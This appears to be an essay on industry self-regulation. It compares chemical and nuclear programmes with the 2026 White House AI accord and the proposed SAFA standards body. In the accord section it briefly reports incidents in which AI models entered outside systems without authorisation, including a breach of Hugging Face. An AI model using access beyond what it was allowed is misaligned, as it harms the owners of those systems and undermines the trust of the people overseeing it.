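Firms that outsiders judge as a group share a reputation, and any one of them can damage it for all. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, compare it to a fishery or a forest that nobody owns and anyone can spoil. They give two reasons why the damage spreads. Firms in one industry use similar processes, so an accident at one is evidence about the rest. Outsiders may also punish the whole group because they can't tell who is at fault. When the US government couldn't tell which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers for the clean-up. In one study that Barnett and King cite, recalls by Ford or Chrysler even cost General Motors more than they cost the company recalling its cars.

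Suppose five developers share a reputation, so an accident at any one costs each of them 10. Four have a 5% chance of an accident each year, and the fifth has a 20% chance. Halving the fifth firm's risk would save each developer an expected 1 a year, or 5 in all. If the work costs 3, the fifth firm won't do it alone, because it would save only 1, but the group would gain by paying for it. Eliminating the risk at one of the safer firms would save each developer only 0.5.

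A body that exists to protect a shared reputation should therefore have wide membership, and the weakest firm is the most important member to include because keeping it out would leave the largest risk untouched. Funding the work is difficult, since each of the other four firms would prefer the rest to cover the cost. One firm might pay alone if it had enough to lose. If an accident anywhere cost the largest developer 40 instead of 10, halving the fifth firm's risk would save the developer 4, more than the 3 the work costs.

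If so, large, well-known firms should be the most eager to join, as should firms that do little besides AI, because a diversified company suffers less when one of its industries falls into disrepute.

### Membership as a signal

A signal is an observable act that reveals a hidden quality because actors who lack the quality find the act too costly to copy. Joining a safety body can be a signal only under conditions that Barnett and King take from the economist Michael Spence. The cost of meeting the rules, or some other barrier, must keep poor performers out, while good performers must still find it worthwhile to join. A credible party, normally an outside auditor, must check that members comply, and outsiders must be able to reward or punish firms individually.

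The first two conditions mean that membership separates careful firms from careless ones only if its benefit is greater than the cost to a careful firm and less than the cost to a careless one. Suppose a firm gains an advantage worth 10 when customers and investors believe it is careful.

| Terms of membership | Cost to a careful firm | Cost to a careless firm | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding rules | 4 | 14 | Careful firms only |
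| Easy rules | 1 | 3 | Both |
| Easy rules, plus a 50% chance that the body expels a careless firm, at a cost to it of 20 | 1 | 3 + 10 = 13 | Careful firms only |

Under the demanding rules, a careful firm gains 6 by joining and a careless one would lose 4. Under the easy rules, both gain, so outsiders can't use membership to tell them apart. The threat of expulsion can keep careless firms out without burdening careful ones. To deter careless firms, the body has to catch a careless member more than 35% of the time if the penalty is 20, or more than 70% if it is 10. The check must also be fairly accurate, because a careful firm facing a 45% risk of wrongful expulsion would have no reason to join either.

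The benefit of 10 won't last long under easy rules, because outsiders will notice that careless firms belong too. If half the members are careful, a sensible customer will value membership at about 5. A careful firm then gains 5 − 1 = 4, less than the 6 it would get from a stricter and more expensive body. Careful firms should therefore press for tougher rules, though they have less reason to if most of the industry is already careful. Once more than 70% of firms are careful, easy membership is worth over 7, so a careful firm gains more than 6 after the cost of 1 and does better than it would in the stricter body.

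The table also gives the badge the same value for every firm, which is doubtful. A firm with a poor record may need it more, because it faces more lawsuits and hostile attention. If membership were worth 16 to such a firm, even a cost of 14 wouldn't keep it out. The result would be adverse selection, in which a scheme tends to attract the least desirable members because they gain most from its name.

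For membership to signal quality, a body must exclude weak firms. This makes it hard for the same body to protect the industry's shared reputation, which requires admitting those firms and improving them. The Frontier Model Forum's entry conditions suggest some interest in exclusivity, but the strength of the signal also depends on what happens to members that later fall short.

### Responsible Care

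The best evidence on these mechanisms comes from the American chemical industry. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public grew suspicious of chemical companies in general. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and industry polls found that most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care, a compulsory programme for its members.

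The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. These prescribed actions without setting targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but left each company to choose its own target. Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender, but it never did in the programme's first decade.

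There was a serious argument that the programme would work anyway. Executives who meet regularly can embarrass a laggard in front of its peers. Written codes may change what managers consider normal, and members can copy each other's cheap methods of cutting waste. Members should have improved faster than other firms if these informal pressures were strong enough, but otherwise some might have used the programme as cover and relaxed their efforts.

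King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested which happened. They followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, using a federal register to which American factories must report their toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what a facility of its size in its branch of the industry would normally emit.

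Members were larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals than other firms, as the shared-reputation account predicts. They also polluted more than other firms in the same branches of the industry, and were more likely to work in dirty branches. King and Lenox read this as a sign of adverse selection.

That reading needs some caution because the programme applied to everyone already in a trade association with origins in 1872, and many of the dirtier firms may have joined long before Responsible Care existed. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left to avoid the association. Their data show that the programme failed to drive poor performers away, which is enough to make membership an unreliable signal. They also note that members may have reported their emissions more accurately and so looked dirtier than they were.

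King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme helped its members improve. In their main models, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to similar facilities. When they controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but there was still no sign of a benefit. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and its rate of improvement rose after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before. King and Lenox raise the possibility that the programme did more to improve non-members than members, by directing public attention to the firms outside it.

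The weak point of this comparison is that firms chose whether to belong. If those with the most difficult pollution problems joined, slow progress might reflect the problems and not the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* tries to address this by using the fact that a company joins as a whole while its plants pollute separately. If, for example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for Dow. Its Louisiana plant is then more likely to belong to the programme too, but the pressure in New Jersey doesn't itself change what the Louisiana plant emits. Such variation in membership lets a researcher estimate the programme's effect separately from the reasons for joining. The method assumes that a cleaner process developed at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the others, and the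 paper includes statistical checks of this assumption.

An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants and found no average reduction in pollution per unit of output, using the number of employees as a proxy for output. The final version covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It found that plants whose owners took part in the programme raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants whose owners did not. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase from membership was equivalent to roughly four years of that decline.

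These findings apply to the programme before 2002, when members did not need certification by an outside party. They also concern only emissions, one of the things the codes covered. A programme could fail to reduce routine pollution but still make a deadly leak less likely, or help people living near a plant prepare for one.

### Why other firms' share prices stopped falling

Barnett and King measured how 92 accidents that injured or killed someone between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they compared a company's share price five days later with the price expected from its usual relation to the market. On average, an accident reduced the value of the company responsible by about 1.4%.

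Before Bhopal, such an accident also reduced the value of other companies in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%, almost as large a share as the company at fault typically lost. After the launch, it was negligible. Barnett and King tested whether this change came from investors forgetting Bhopal, but the number of days since the disaster did not explain it.

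The study also separates shared reputation from signalling. Members did not lose less than non-members when another company had an accident, as they should have if membership had signalled that a firm was safe. But after 1989, an accident at a member's plant did less harm to the rest of the industry than one at a non-member's plant.

Barnett and King's explanation is that the programme made members better at informing people before and after an accident. Companies gave thousands of plant tours and worked with local officials, and the association improved its emergency response centre. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears, though he still expected accidents. If people already know roughly how dangerous a plant is, an accident there tells them less about all the others.

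The industry's reputation recovered even though the pollution studies found nothing in members' emissions to justify it. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who overfish lose the fish, while a chemical company that pollutes loses only if the public holds it against the industry. A trade association can therefore serve its members by improving public perceptions without reducing pollution. The reassurance was not necessarily false, since the tours may have given people accurate information about the risk of accidents, which emissions data don't measure.

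The results also don't explain why any individual firm joined. Since non-members got the same protection, a firm could have stayed out and saved the cost. The largest companies may have had enough at stake to pay anyway, and smaller ones may have wanted the trade association's other services.

### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

American nuclear utilities solved a similar problem differently. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, investors marked down electric utilities in general, and the nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Its founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". INPO inspects its members' plants with teams that include experienced staff on loan from utilities, so operators in effect judge one another.

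King and Lenox, drawing on Joseph Rees's work, say INPO succeeded in reducing the risk of accidents and give several reasons why it did better than Responsible Care. It had far fewer members, and because the government regulated the electricity market, they had less reason to cut corners to compete. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has no power to close a plant, but it twice gave its own critical assessment to the Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

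Financial incentives reinforced this. A mutual insurer owned by the utilities considers INPO's ratings when it sets their premiums, so a poorly run plant pays more even without an accident. Federal law also requires all reactor operators to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than the responsible operator's own insurance will cover, so the shared fate INPO's chairman described is also financial.

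In terms of the earlier table, the Commission and the insurer penalize carelessness even when INPO itself is lenient. But every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so membership doesn't distinguish one from another. INPO shows that penalties can also help a body protect a shared reputation, by forcing the weakest member to improve when persuasion fails. Expulsion would be the wrong penalty for that purpose, because the expelled plant would keep running and could still have an accident.

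The comparison is between two industries that differ in many ways, so we can't tell how much of INPO's success came from the threat of a shutdown and how much from having few members and little competition. Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few firms, but they compete intensely.

### The company commitments of 2023 and 2024

The first large set of voluntary promises by AI developers came out of a White House meeting in July 2023. Seven companies made eight commitments, including testing models before release, sharing information about risks, and protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it). By the summer of 2024, 16 companies had signed.

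In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company might guard its weights well but say little about how. Still, they suggest that the White House commitments worked badly as a signal, because companies with very different records could all be signatories, and none lost that status for doing poorly. Failing to disclose security measures is also a problem because customers can't reward precautions they don't know about.

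At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Many of them had also signed the White House commitments, which were harder to check. Each framework would set out the level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below that level.

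Several signatories had published nothing by the deadline, and xAI had published only a draft. Anyone could see who was late, so the promise has some value as a signal, unlike the commitment on model weights. But being late carried no penalty beyond bad publicity. A careless company can also easily write a framework, particularly if it sets its own thresholds. The harder part of the promise is to stop developing a model that can't be made safe, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had reached the point where it should stop.

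### The White House accord

The 2026 accord followed a run of accidents, as the shared-reputation account would predict. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its models got into outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face happened in July, and the accord was signed on 29 September. Nothing comparable preceded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, so a damaged reputation is a weaker explanation for the Forum.

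The accord has gone by two names. In October, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, and other commentators called it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) gives its title as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the Joint Commitment as its subtitle. On the day he signed the accord, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

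The signatures are those of Trump and six executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The text is only a page long, not counting the signatures. According to the passages quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company must put in place four layers of control:

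- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These must also ensure that models don't break into technical systems.
- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
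- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The text says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, but that the companies will carry them out either way.

The accord closely resembles Responsible Care. It requires each company to have certain functions and procedures, but its four layers don't set a maximum level of risk for a model or require a company to stop training if an audit goes badly. The company hires its own auditor, whose findings go to the company's board and need not be published. The accord is stronger in one respect than the early chemical programme, which relied on members' self-assessments and had no outside auditors.

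The internal team could also matter if it has real authority. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing. A team with the power to insist on a proper check might have prevented this, but one that could only write memos would probably have done no better than the staff who raised concerns.

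CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that administration officials met the signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls and to "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance. Deadlines make vague promises easier to check, at least if the companies announce that they have met them. But the companies could meet all of these dates without making any model safer, and the commitment is worded most weakly for the board review, where directors would have to confront a bad result.

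A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding", and both Duball and Baker Botts found no enforcement mechanism. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that falsely claimed to have kept its commitments might face a deception charge. A company that broke them without claiming to have kept them would avoid that charge. OpenAI already faces a class action over Hugging Face, but the suit relies on existing law and would have gone ahead without the accord.

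The accord is therefore close to the second row of the table, where the rules are easy for everyone to follow. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to admit outside evaluators, so the third layer requires little more of them. A careless developer would have more to do, because it would have to build controls it doesn't yet have. But if it can choose a lenient auditor and keep the report private, the difference may be small. Both kinds of company then benefit from signing, because a bad audit wouldn't hurt them.

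The mix of signatories also suggests that outsiders can learn almost nothing about how careful a company is from the fact that it signed. Amodei has pressed hardest for the industry to slow down and Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination, yet both signed. Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, also signed, while Microsoft and Amazon, both on the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 list, did not. It would be hard to argue that the signatories are the safe companies and the rest are unsafe. Counting incidents doesn't help either, because the companies that have disclosed the most may be more honest about them, just as members of Responsible Care may have reported their emissions more carefully.

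The defence of a shared reputation explains broad membership better. At the signing Huang said that developers were "moving together as one", which makes sense if the public is inclined to blame them all for one developer's accident. But the explanation fits only partly, because the accord covers six companies and a developer outside it could still have an accident that damages everyone's reputation. Baker Botts reports criticism that the accord's controls don't appear to apply to the broader industry. The theory also implies that the safer signatories should help the weakest one improve, but the only provision that might lead to this is the promise to meet and develop standards.

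The accord will be difficult to test in the way King and Lenox tested Responsible Care. They had ten years of emissions reports, which federal law required from both members and non-members, and could compare members with well over a thousand firms outside the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that in concentrated industries nearly all firms tend to join such a scheme at once, which leaves no comparison group. Most of the leading American developers signed the accord on the same afternoon. A study of share prices would have more data once more AI companies are publicly traded. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when their models broke into other companies' systems, and the listed signatories have other large businesses that would limit any fall in their share prices.

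If the accord needs a penalty that the government won't supply, insurers might supply it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation and that developers face a collective action problem in preventing it. The paper proposes a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers, that would insure a few major companies against catastrophic accidents. An insurer can charge a careless company more, make cover conditional on safety practices, and refuse to pay if the company was grossly negligent. Each of these measures would make carelessness more expensive, as the signalling condition requires. A mutual would also give every developer a direct financial interest in the others' safety.

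Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although he says it didn't fund the research. He acknowledges that insurers have sometimes set prices too low to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. He doesn't expect developers to set up such an insurer by themselves, and thinks the government would have to require them to buy the cover.

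## Influence over rules and competitors

Developers care about the laws they face as well as their public image. A joint body can help them persuade legislators that no law is necessary or, if a law is coming anyway, let them supply its contents. It can also set requirements that its founders meet more easily than their competitors do. These interests can conflict, because a company that wants no law has reason to dislike a body whose rules a legislature could easily adopt.

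### Making a law less likely

Companies pre-empt regulation when they act voluntarily to make a law less likely or milder. (American lawyers also use "pre-emption" to mean a federal law overriding a state law.) Suppose a proposed law would cost each of five developers 100 and has a 0.6 chance of passing. If all five adopt voluntary safety measures, at a cost of 20 each, the chance falls to 0.3. Each firm's expected loss from the law then falls by 30, which leaves it 10 better off after paying for the measures. A firm that acts alone cuts the chance by only 0.06, so it gains 6, spends 20 and ends up 14 worse off.

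Even when joint action is worthwhile, each firm is tempted to free ride. If four firms adopt the measures and the fifth doesn't, the chance of a law is 0.36. The fifth firm then expects to lose 36, compared with 50 if it had taken part. A joint body can make the measures a condition of membership, as Responsible Care did, but this only works on firms that value membership. Legislators could also solve the problem. If a single holdout returned the chance of a law to 0.6, the fifth firm would expect to lose 60 and would do better by joining in.

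Joint action stops paying when the threat is weak. The table assumes that the measures always halve the chance of a law.

| Chance of a law without the measures | Expected loss without the measures | Expected loss with the measures, including their cost | Change for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 | 50 | 10 better off |
| 0.4 | 40 | 40 | No change |
| 0.2 | 20 | 30 | 10 worse off |

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), which Lyon later explained in the magazine *Regulation* (2003), extends this argument to include the people who want the law. Campaigning is expensive, so they will do it only if they expect enough in return. Suppose a campaign costs 30 and would certainly win a law worth 50 to the public, a net gain of 20. If firms voluntarily deliver measures worth 25, the law would add only another 25, which is less than the cost of the campaign,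 so nobody campaigns.

The firms avoid a political fight and can choose their own methods, while the public gets 25 instead of 20. Firms have to deliver at least 20 to prevent the campaign, because the public would gain that much by fighting, so pre-emption can't leave the public worse off in this example. Lyon similarly argues that if the voluntary measures prove inadequate, activists can still use the resources they saved to press for a law later. But firms can offer much less when campaigning is difficult. If a campaign cost 45, measures worth 5 would be enough to prevent it.

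This result depends on two conditions that may not hold for AI. First, the public must be able to judge the value of the measures, and the low disclosure scores of the companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments suggest that it often can't. Second, the public must be able to act later, which helps little if the harm is irreversible or if a federal law has by then barred the states from acting.

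Companies can also try to stop a rule directly, which may cost them much less than adopting safety measures. In May 2026 President Trump abandoned an executive order on the day he had planned to sign it. The order would have given the government access to the most powerful models for up to 90 days before release. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, technology companies had pushed to shorten the period to 14 days, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, called the president to object. Semafor's *Musk, Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* also credits Musk and Zuckerberg with persuading the White House to drop it, but Musk and Meta said the two men spoke to Trump only after he had decided. OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor's source.

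Sacks reportedly feared that the voluntary review could become mandatory, although the draft explicitly said it should not be read as a licensing requirement. His objection contradicts the pre-emption argument, since voluntary measures may make a law more likely if they create the tests, staff and habits it would need.

Lyon observes that industries tend to regulate themselves when the threat of legislation is strong, whereas the US government tends to create voluntary programmes when political resistance has made stronger measures impossible. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed taxing energy, gave up within months, and turned to subsidies and voluntary schemes. The White House accord followed the failure of a more ambitious federal plan, so it fits the pattern of government programmes more closely than that of industry self-regulation. Lyon warns that companies will fight harder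 against a binding rule if they expect a milder voluntary programme to replace it.

### Shaping the law that comes

Companies that expect a law have a reason to help write it, and those that already meet its likely requirements may want it to pass. Lyon gives the example of Alcoa, an aluminium producer that had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level. An Alcoa executive supported mandatory climate legislation and stressed that it should account for past cuts when allocating emission permits.

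OpenAI published a proposal for a federal AI law on 2 June 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the law would adopt provisions from recent and pending state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and then override the states. It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI models. The White House had issued an executive order on advanced AI the day before, and two members of Congress from opposing parties had a draft bill.

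OpenAI would have accepted duties that some states already imposed in exchange for one set of rules that no state could tighten, so it was not trying to avoid all regulation. Whether this trade is good for the public depends on how much stricter the states would otherwise have become.

In June the government gave developers another reason to want settled rules. The commerce secretary placed Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after Anthropic launched them, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide overnight. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the company then negotiated for two and a half weeks without an established procedure. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government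 had vetted. Developers could no longer assume that they would avoid government intervention if they rejected a standards body.

Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his plan for such a body on 14 July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* models the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The industry would probably provide most of its funding, because testing requires expensive experts and computing power. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the body's board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

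The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, and would revise them as capabilities improved. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being sold in the United States. The tests would cover dangers such as cyber attacks and biological threats, and check for signs of deception. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. If the danger grew serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

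Within a day, the chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the plan, and Musk called it a good starting point for discussion. Amodei agreed that the government should regulate frontier models, but he wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objected to the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan. He said international standards bodies for banking and money laundering had worked because non-compliance carried real penalties, and that with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". The plan would meet this objection only if its second, mandatory stage took effect. Even then, TechCentral points out, the government would keep the export-control powers it had used in June, so the plan would not fully protect developers from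 another sudden order.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Trump administration considered creating the body itself. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials circulated a draft order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with the most advanced models. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, described it as a public-private organisation that would supervise model releases, and reported on 28 August that progress had stalled. A week later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that Zuckerberg had called Trump about the proposal.

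Stan reports that the plan stalled because the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, 李 attributes the delay to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both may be right, since the two executives' opposition could have reduced support for the draft among officials.

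The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved, according to 李. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had been discussing a standards body before Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September. On 15 September, OpenAI publicly confirmed that the three were working together on an idea from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

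The body's provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), emerged nine days later. The name and most of the details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan, so they are less certain than the project's existence. A working group was considering candidates to lead the body, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who advised the Biden administration; and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached some of these people.

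According to 李, SAFA would have four main functions:

- It would support third-party testing of models before developers deploy them.
- It would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments.
- It would certify independent auditors.

The last function, certifying auditors, could matter beyond SAFA's members. It would make it harder for signatories of the White House accord to choose lenient auditors, if SAFA rejected such auditors and the signatories agreed to use only certified ones. But three of the companies that need auditors would then be running the body that decides which auditors qualify.

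The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up with frontier models and wanted to supplement its tests. In October the AI Security Institute, Britain's government testing body, named one of its partners as the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). This appears to be CAISI under a new name.

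SAFA's scope was also undecided. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. The standards could apply to them later if their models reached a capability threshold, which SAFA would set.

Without the government, the plan lacks compulsory membership, an essential part of the FINRA model. Federal law requires most American brokers that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker that FINRA expels can lose its business. A developer could leave SAFA and keep selling its models. Stan notes that reports of the plan do not describe any enforcement powers. SAFA might still be stricter than the Frontier Model Forum if its founders signed contracts that let it inspect or fine them, but nobody has reported that they intend to.

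SAFA did not appear to have launched by early December 2026, but it had not missed a deadline. OpenAI's September statement described work on a proposed body, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were targeting the end of 2026 or early 2027. The evidence so far concerns the founders' plans, so no one can yet judge how they would enforce SAFA's rules.

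### Whether a threat of law remained

The companies continued with SAFA after the White House lost interest, which counts against the simplest version of the pre-emption argument, that they wanted SAFA only to avert a federal law. However, federal action was not the only threat they faced.

State laws were a more immediate concern. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) reports that Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state AI regulation. By November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had nevertheless signed two more laws, one on independent organisations that verify AI safety and another creating a state register of AI auditors. On 18 November he published experts' recommendations for much stricter rules, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under these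 recommendations, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more capable AI.

Suppose the chance of a federal law falls from 0.4 to 0.1 while the chance of a state law stays at 0.5. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one passes falls only from 0.7 to 0.55. Assume, as in the earlier example, that a developer would lose 100 if either or both passed. Joint measures that halved the remaining chance would save each firm an expected 27.5 at a cost of 20, so the measures would still be worthwhile. If firms considered only the federal law, they would count an expected saving of just 5 against the same cost.

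Congress was still considering AI regulation, although it was moving slowly before the November elections. The European Union already had a binding AI law, and the British government planned to use its G20 presidency to build a regulatory coalition, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). A voluntary American body's standards might influence how foreign regulators write their own, though the body could not repeal the European law. Hassabis said he wanted the American framework to become a starting point for international standards.

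The threat of legislation therefore remained serious enough that pre-empting it could have been a motive. But the California recommendations suggest that this strategy was not working. The announcement presented them as a response to Washington's decision to let AI companies police themselves, and said that the state should set baseline standards, "not companies themselves". By then, the companies' own plan had been publicly known for two months. California could still enact less than the experts recommended, and it might have a reason to do so if SAFA works.

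Pre-emption also fits poorly with what the founders asked for. They first wanted federal oversight, and Hassabis's plan included mandatory tests. A company whose only aim was to avoid a law would not ask for one. A sceptic could reply that they risked little by asking, because the administration was unlikely to agree. David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, said self-policing was "no substitute for hard law". The companies' response to a bill that is likely to pass would be better evidence of their motives than their support for a federal regulator while Washington was unwilling to create one.

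The wish to shape a law fits the founders' conduct better. A company that expects strict state laws and unpredictable federal orders might prefer a national body whose tests it helped design, even if passing them later became compulsory. This explanation fits OpenAI best, since its proposal would have overridden state laws. It fits Anthropic less well, because the agency Amodei proposed could have blocked a release whether or not developers liked its rules.

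Meta's and Nvidia's opposition is easier to understand if they saw the body as a step towards a law. Both companies signed the White House accord, which carries no penalties, so they don't object to every joint commitment. Meta had also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and probably still did in July, when TechCentral described xAI as the only major frontier developer outside it. A government-backed regulator would be much harder to ignore. If Zuckerberg and Huang thought a federal law was unlikely without the proposed body, they had good reason to oppose the body even if they cared about safety.

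### Raising competitors' costs

A requirement can help the company that proposed it by hurting competitors more. Much of the cost of testing a model or preparing a safety report depends little on how many customers the developer has, so the burden relative to revenue is heaviest for small companies. If complying with a safety standard cost $50 million a year, a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while one with revenue of $200 million would spend 25%.

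The large developer must still recover its own $50 million, however. If it earns 20 cents of profit on each additional dollar of sales, it needs $250 million in new sales. That is more than the smaller company's entire revenue, so driving out that one competitor would not repay the cost. The standard could pay for itself if it held back many competitors, or one that would otherwise have become very large. It would also pay if it matched what the large developer already did, because the developer's extra cost would be close to zero.

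Lyon's example is DuPont, once the world's leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. By the 1970s its patents had expired and CFCs had become a low-margin commodity. In 1987 an international agreement, the Montreal Protocol, called for a 50% cut in production by 1999. After new evidence of damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont offered to stop all CFC production by 1999 and sped up its research into alternatives. In 1990 governments amended the protocol to require a complete phase-out by 2000. DuPont was well ahead in developing alternatives, so it gained more from the phase-out than any other company.

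Governments could also infer from DuPont's offer to replace CFCs voluntarily that other companies could probably do so at a reasonable cost. Lyon thinks the environmental benefit was large and probably outweighed any loss of competition. A rule may therefore be justified even if it gives a company a commercial advantage.

Another of his examples turned out worse. American producers of high-sulphur coal joined environmentalists in supporting a rule that every new coal-fired power station must have scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from smoke. The rule applied even to stations that burned low-sulphur coal, so the companies that mined it lost their advantage. The environmentalists may have been entirely sincere, but the rule protected the producers of dirtier coal.

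Lyon distinguishes voluntary action by a whole industry, which usually aims to prevent regulation, from action by individual firms that hope regulation will hurt their rivals. SAFA falls between the two because three leading developers would found it and many of their competitors would not take part at first. The founders could use it to respond to a threat to the whole industry, as the chemical companies used Responsible Care, or to turn their own practices into requirements for everyone else.

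Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Evidence that safety tests work would not answer that objection. Andrew Ferguson likewise directed his warning about "moat digging", mentioned earlier, at companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together.

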